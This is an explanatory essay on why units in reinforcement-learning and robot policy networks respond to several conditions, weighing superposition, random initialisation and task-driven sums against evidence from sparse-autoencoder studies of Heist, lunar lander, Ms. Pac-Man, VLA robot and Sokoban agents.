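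Only the pressure to use few entries discourages this solution. If that pressure is weak, copying is barely penalized, and a copy would reconstruct the channels almost perfectly. Performance recovered and variance explained, which was close to 100%, both measure accuracy, not sparsity. The deciding figure is the average number of active entries at each position. If it is around 30 out of 128, the autoencoders may well have copied the channels, and if it is 2 or 3, they can't have. For comparison, Haider and colleagues used two autoencoders for a language model in which an average of 226 out of about 16,000 entries (1.4%) and 153 out of about 65,000 (0.2%) were active on a sample, whereas the copy can have 25% active. One could also check directly whether each entry in the Heist autoencoders writes to just one channel.

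Even a sparser autoencoder might not separate the targets. An autoencoder's entry usually has a single flat boundary, like a first-layer ReLU unit. Suppose the red, green and blue keys produce levels 2, 3 and 4 of the same combination of channels. No flat boundary has level 3 on one side and both 2 and 4 on the other, so no such entry can be active for the green key alone. If the network encodes targets by level, at least some of the autoencoder's entries must therefore respond to more than one target. The result fits the researchers' account, but it would look the same if the autoencoder had just copied its input.

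The test of what the entries do also has a problem. In a maze with one target in each arm, the researchers set a single spot in one channel or entry to a chosen value and recorded which target the agent pursued. Different values led to different targets, but most of the values that worked were well beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activity. The network hardly ever produces such values itself, so the later layers' reactions to them are a poor guide to how those layers behave in ordinary play. The researchers acknowledge this and give more weight to the clamping experiments, because those use zero, which is a normal value.

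Their conclusion may still be right for a simpler reason that doesn't depend on an autoencoder. The agent has to fetch all three keys and the gem, so a channel that responds to all four has an obvious common meaning. One could test whether such a channel is polysemantic by looking for responses to something that isn't a target, such as a particular wall pattern in a part of the maze where the agent has nothing left to do.

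## Why one unit comes to serve several conditions

Researchers have proposed three main causes for a unit responding to unrelated conditions: a shortage of units, the random start of training, and the arithmetic that a task requires. These lead to different predictions about the effect of widening or retraining the network.

### More features than units

According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer can store more features than it has units, as long as few of them are present at once. Suppose that two units have to keep track of three yes-or-no features:

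| Feature present | Output of unit 1 | Output of unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 |

Units in the next layer can still detect each feature from the two outputs h₁ and h₂:

- A is present if max(0, h₁ − h₂) is above zero.
- B is present if max(0, h₂ − h₁) is above zero.
- C is present if max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 1) is above zero.

The best formula for unit 1 is "A or C", even if A and C have nothing in common. The scheme fails when A and B occur together, because the outputs are then the same as for C. If each feature is independently present in 5% of states, A and B occur together in only 0.25% of states, compared with 25% if each is present half the time.

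Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, express this trade-off as a budget. They define the capacity of feature i as

capacityᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Wᵢ lists the weights from feature i to each unit and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature whose weights overlap with no other feature's has a capacity of 1. In the example, A and B have 1/2 each and C has 2/3, which makes 5/3 in total. The total can never exceed the number of units, here two.

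They then worked out how a simple network should divide this capacity among features. With six equally important features and three units, any features that share get a capacity of 1/2 each. A feature at least 2.5 times as important as the others gets a whole unit's worth, however rare it is. Sharing also depends on the features' kurtosis, which is high for a quantity that usually stays near its average but occasionally goes far from it. If the kurtosis is no higher than 3, the value for a bell curve, sharing never helps in this model, so the three most important features get a whole unit's worth each and the rest get none. A yes-or-no condition has a kurtosis above 3 only if it holds in less than about 21% of cases or more than about 79%.

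Two features can even share one dimension if one makes the dimension's value positive and the other makes it negative. Shi and colleagues found that reconstruction with a ReLU approaches perfection as the features become rarer, while a weighted sum alone always leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

The evidence that trained networks use superposition is mostly indirect. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), an early source for the hypothesis, reports that its small models contain both polysemantic units and units with one clear meaning, as real networks do. But other causes could produce the same mixture. Suppose two units store two features along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). These directions are orthogonal, so each feature has a full dimension to itself (a capacity of 1), yet both units help represent both features. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition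 by overlapping feature directions from which a decoder can recover each feature, not by how single units respond.

Finding clear features with a sparse autoencoder isn't conclusive either, because Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

### Chance at the start of training

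A unit can also come to represent two features even when plenty of other units are free. Haider and colleagues cite Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who show that the random weights at the start of training can cause this by placing a unit near several concepts at once.

A unit could easily come to serve several conditions by chance. Suppose that each feature ends up in whichever unit happened to respond to it most strongly at the start, and that every unit is equally likely. With 8 features and 64 units, the chance that at least two features share a unit is about 37%. With 16 features it is about 87%, even though at least three-quarters of the units remain unused. This is the birthday problem, in which a small group of people is surprisingly likely to include two with the same birthday.

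*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) provides some evidence that the starting weights matter. When its networks started with negative biases, many units each came to represent a single feature, even though the features outnumbered the units. This didn't happen with a different start. The networks with single-feature units performed no worse, so the task didn't require units to represent several features.

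Noise during training may also lead one unit to serve several conditions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes Marshall and Kirchner's hypothesis that dropout, which switches off random units during training, encourages a network to keep redundant copies of features, and that these copies make units polysemantic. Jiang and colleagues don't mention using dropout, so it is unlikely to explain the polysemantic units in the lander agent.

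### Adding position and velocity

A control task gives a network good reasons to add its inputs together. To stop a craft above the pad, the agent has to begin braking before it gets there, and how early depends on both its position and its speed. In the lander's readings, a horizontal position of x is 10x units from the centre of the pad, and a horizontal velocity of v is 5v units per second. At its present speed, the craft will therefore be 10x + 5v units to the right of the centre one second from now. A unit that computes

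h = max(0, 10x + 5v − 1)

fires if that distance will be more than one unit. It stays off for a craft that is 3 units to the right but moving left at 3 units per second, which needs no further push. It fires for a craft that is 1 unit to the left but moving right at the same speed. The hand-written controller that comes with the simulator also relies on such a sum, choosing the angle at which to tilt the craft from half its position reading plus its velocity reading.

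As with the miniature unit that computed y + v, a formula built from intervals would probably describe this unit as "far to the right, or moving right quickly". Both conditions come from one quantity, the craft's predicted position.

Fanthomme and Monasson (2020), in *Low-Dimensional Manifolds Support Multiplexed Integrations in Recurrent Neural Networks*, found this kind of mixing even without a shortage of units. They trained networks to keep several running totals at once, one for each input signal, with older inputs gradually fading. The networks had far more units than totals, but each unit still carried information about all the totals, to varying degrees, whether or not the units used a ReLU.

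The random start probably contributed to this result. In most of their experiments, Fanthomme and Monasson fixed the input and output connections at random values, so every unit received some of each signal from the beginning. They report that training these connections as well did not qualitatively change how the network represented the totals.

Suppose that in the simplest version of their network, the units have no ReLU, the connections between them start at zero, the two signals are independent, and each signal has its own group of units for both input and output. A connection between the groups could then only add error, because one signal would leak into the other's total. Gradient descent would leave those connections at zero, so no unit would mix the two signals. In an ordinary lander network, by contrast, every unit in the first layer is connected to all eight readings.

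### Eight readings and 64 units

The three causes should leave different traces in a policy network:

| Cause | Which conditions share a unit | After retraining from new random weights | In wider layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition | Ones that seldom occur together | Pairings may change | Sharing stops once there are enough units |
| Chance | Any | Pairings change | Sharing becomes rarer |
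| A useful sum | Ones that call for similar actions | Similar sums return | Mixing remains |

The lander network has 64 units in each layer, more than enough for its eight inputs, but it may compute many more features than it has inputs. The 26 concepts that Jiang and colleagues used allow 289 pairs drawn from two different readings, such as "low and tilted to the left". If the agent needed even a quarter of these pairs as separate features, they would outnumber the units in a layer. Computing features also takes more units than storing them. Shi and colleagues report that, for certain families of yes-or-no tasks, a network needs wider layers to compute every task than to store only the answers.

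Superposition is a less likely cause in the last hidden layer, where neurons 9, 19 and 41 are. Only weighted sums follow that layer, so no later ReLU can separate features that share units. In the example with A, B and C, if the two units connect directly to a Q-value, C's effect on it must equal A's effect plus B's, so the network can't use the two units to give all three features independent effects. This argument doesn't apply to the first two layers, whose outputs pass through further ReLUs.

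Another reason neuron 41 is a poor candidate for superposition is that its formula is true for much of every flight, and superposition works best for rare features. A useful sum, such as one that favours the left engine, fits the neuron's conditions better.

Chance is harder to exclude, because Jiang and colleagues describe neurons from what is probably a single network. The obvious test is to train ten landers from different random weights and run them all on the same recorded states. If neuron 41 computes a sum that the task requires, most of the other networks should contain a unit, or a combination of units, with nearly the same outputs, whereas a pairing of conditions that arose by chance should rarely recur.

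### Wider layers and lower scores

Jiang and colleagues trained lander networks of several sizes and measured the mean Jaccard similarity J between neurons and their best-matching formulas. All the networks solved the task. The mean J fell steadily as the layers became wider, and it was highest with three layers. Jiang and colleagues attribute the fall to a larger network spreading what it has learned about the task over more units.

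This seems to contradict the capacity argument that extra units should make sharing less necessary. It also seems to conflict with *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, where wider networks had more single-meaning units, and the number kept growing with width even after performance stopped improving. But the researchers knew the features in those toy tasks in advance and could compare each unit with the right list. In the lander, J depends on a fixed vocabulary with four intervals per reading, so a neuron can have one precise meaning and still score badly.

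For example, suppose a unit in a narrow network fires when the horizontal position is between 0.12 and 0.23. This is exactly one of the intervals in the vocabulary, so J is 1. In a wider network, two units might split the interval, with one firing from 0.12 to 0.175 and the other from 0.175 to 0.23. Each unit has a single, more specific meaning. But the closest concept in the vocabulary is still the whole interval, which is true in about twice as many states as either unit fires in, so each J falls to about 1/2.

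Firing rates could have a similar effect. If units in wider networks fire less often, an always-true formula scores lower, which lowers the minimum possible score for the best formula. The average also excludes neurons that fire in less than 5% of states, and the share of such neurons may change with width.

A finer vocabulary would help separate these possibilities. If the wide networks' scores recover when each reading has eight or sixteen intervals, their units have become more specialised. If the scores recover only when the vocabulary includes weighted sums, the units are adding readings. If the scores stay low relative to the firing rates after both changes, real polysemanticity becomes more plausible.

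A similar reason may explain why a few layers score better than one. First-layer units have flat boundaries, which fit the box-shaped regions in the vocabulary badly, whereas deeper units can form corners and bands. This would not explain why the score falls again with more than three layers.

### Pulling a Ms. Pac-Man agent apart

If superposition is the cause, a sparse autoencoder should be able to separate the features. In *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness*, DuPlessie (2026) tried this on 24 DQN agents, each trained for 20,000 games of Atari Ms. Pac-Man. Their average scores ranged from 358 to 2,411 points.

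DuPlessie gave each agent an autoencoder with 2,048 entries for the 512 units in its last hidden layer. For every frame, the autoencoder kept its 50 largest entries and set the rest to zero. In 2,500 test games, between 70% and 85% of the entries never became active. In 17 of the 24 autoencoders, fewer than 512 entries were ever active, which is fewer than one per unit.

The best agents tended to have a moderate number of live entries. In the slides *Characterizing Interpretable Features of Reinforcement Learning Models*, DuPlessie (2025) suggested that 400 to 550 may be the "true" number of features for this game and network size. The curve relating live entries to performance explains only a third of the variation among 24 agents, so it is weak evidence for an exact number.

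The slides also raise the possibility that a strong bias against superposition limits the agents to their 512 units. A less interesting explanation may be that the autoencoders copied the units, which was also a concern with the Heist agent. If no more than 50 of the 512 units are usually active at once, an autoencoder can reproduce them by giving each unit its own entry, so it never needs more than 512 entries.

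The sparsity limit was also fairly loose. With 50 of the 400 live entries active at a time, the average live entry is active in 12.5% of frames. DuPlessie considers entries active in more than about 10% of frames unlikely to be interpretable.

Some entries had a clear meaning. Entry 748, active in about 8% of frames, responds most strongly when the player leaves the bottom-right corner after collecting a power-up, and it makes moving down or right less likely. Entry 63 has two triggers. In the more common case, it makes the player more likely to continue up and to the right towards a power-up. In the other, it makes moving right more likely and moving left less likely, which may help the player catch a ghost in the upper right.

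DuPlessie calls entry 63 a failure of the autoencoder and finds it puzzling, because more than a thousand unused entries could have separated the two triggers. But training may not have been able to use them. It mainly adjusts the 50 entries active on a frame, so an entry that is never among them can stay dead even if it would have been useful. The two triggers may also be related, since both involve something to eat in the upper right and the entry encourages moving right. One could test this by placing other things worth eating in that part of the maze.

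### Robots that learned from demonstrations

Autoencoders have separated features more clearly in much larger robot policies. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) studied three of these, OpenVLA, LingBot-VLA and π0.5. They control robot arms from camera images and written instructions, and they learned mainly by imitating recorded demonstrations, not from rewards.

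Researchers trained autoencoders with 16,384 entries on a 4,096-coordinate layer of OpenVLA, with about 40 to 50 entries active at a time. They then matched the entries to a fixed list of concepts, such as "the bowl is grasped" or "the arm moves down next". An entry got a name only if the concept was true at least 90% of the time when the entry was active, and the entry was active in at least 5% of the cases where the concept was true. The name also had to meet both limits on episodes not used to choose it.

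Depending on the set of tasks, 15 to 31 entries kept names for upcoming actions, and 13 to 28 kept names for the state of the robot or its surroundings. No raw coordinate in the layer kept a name, nor did any neuron in OpenVLA's feed-forward layers or any entry learned from an untrained copy of the policy.

The contrast was smaller in the other policies. On one LingBot-VLA task, the autoencoder's entries covered 37 to 39 of 74 concepts, compared with 29 for raw coordinates with positive values. Most of the difference came from concepts about the robot's state, because many coordinates already tracked the upcoming movement.

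To test the names, Ahmed and colleagues clamped entries while OpenVLA controlled the arm. For 12 of 14 movements, clamping one entry raised the share of steps in which the arm moved in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92%. For those 12 movements, clamping other entries or a random direction never raised it by more than 8 percentage points. In π0.5, clamping an entry moved the arm along the named axis but in the opposite direction, so a name that correctly describes when an entry is active can still be wrong about its effect.

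Results like these depend on how researchers build the autoencoder. Ahmed and colleagues mention an earlier study in which Swann and colleagues (2026) averaged all the activations from each frame before training their autoencoder. At most one in ten of the resulting entries were general, and the rest responded to a narrow set of episodes or scenes.

Ahmed and colleagues attribute the mixing in single coordinates to superposition. Their results show that the features don't line up with coordinates or neurons, but the named concepts number only in the dozens, and the layer has 4,096 coordinates, enough for each concept to have its own orthogonal direction. If those directions were rotated relative to the coordinates, the results would look the same. Supporting superposition specifically would require finding more recoverable features than dimensions, or showing that features interfere when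 they occur together.

### Channels with one role in Sokoban

Reinforcement learning agents can also have units with fairly clear roles. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels in the three recurrent layers of their Sokoban agent, which had trained for 2 billion steps on 900,000 levels.

| Role | Channels |
|---|---|
| Path of a box in one direction | 20 |
| Path of the agent in one direction | 10 |
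| Next action in one direction | 8 |
| Position of targets, sometimes also of boxes or the agent | 8 |
| Paths in two or more directions | 29 |
| No role found | 21 |

Thirty-eight channels (40%) represent one direction of movement, and 29 combine several. Describing a combined channel requires an "or", as in "a path leads up or left from here", but the conditions joined by the "or" are obviously related. The best candidates for polysemantic channels are among the 21 with no identified role, though these may instead each have a single meaning that nobody recognised.

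Edits to the channels mostly support these labels. By changing the next-action channels, Taufeeque and colleagues could make the agent take a different action about 99% of the time, and their edits to the box-path channels succeeded 86% of the time. They also tested the 37 channels that represent next actions or objects or have no known role. Erasing what these channels had stored from the previous step reduced the number of levels solved by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen path channels. The channels with no known role therefore probably matter less to the agent's plans than the path channels do.

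A shortage of channels doesn't seem to explain the combined channels, because the network uses six channels for boxes moving right and another six for boxes moving down. These extra channels are more than spare copies, since some hold plans for the next ten steps or so and others hold later plans, and having channels in several layers lets a plan spread across the grid faster. The single-direction channels probably didn't arise by chance either. Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more networks from different random weights, and an automatic method found between 28 and 36 such channels in each.

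The labels are still simplified. One channel listed under "box moves right" also responds to the agent's upcoming moves down. Another, listed under "agent moves down", is negative where the agent will move down without pushing a box and positive where it will move up. This resembles the scheme where two features share one dimension with opposite signs. The two moves rarely interfere, since the agent can't leave a square in both directions at once. With the threshold β at zero, a formula fitted to this channel would be "agent moves up", which omits its listed role.
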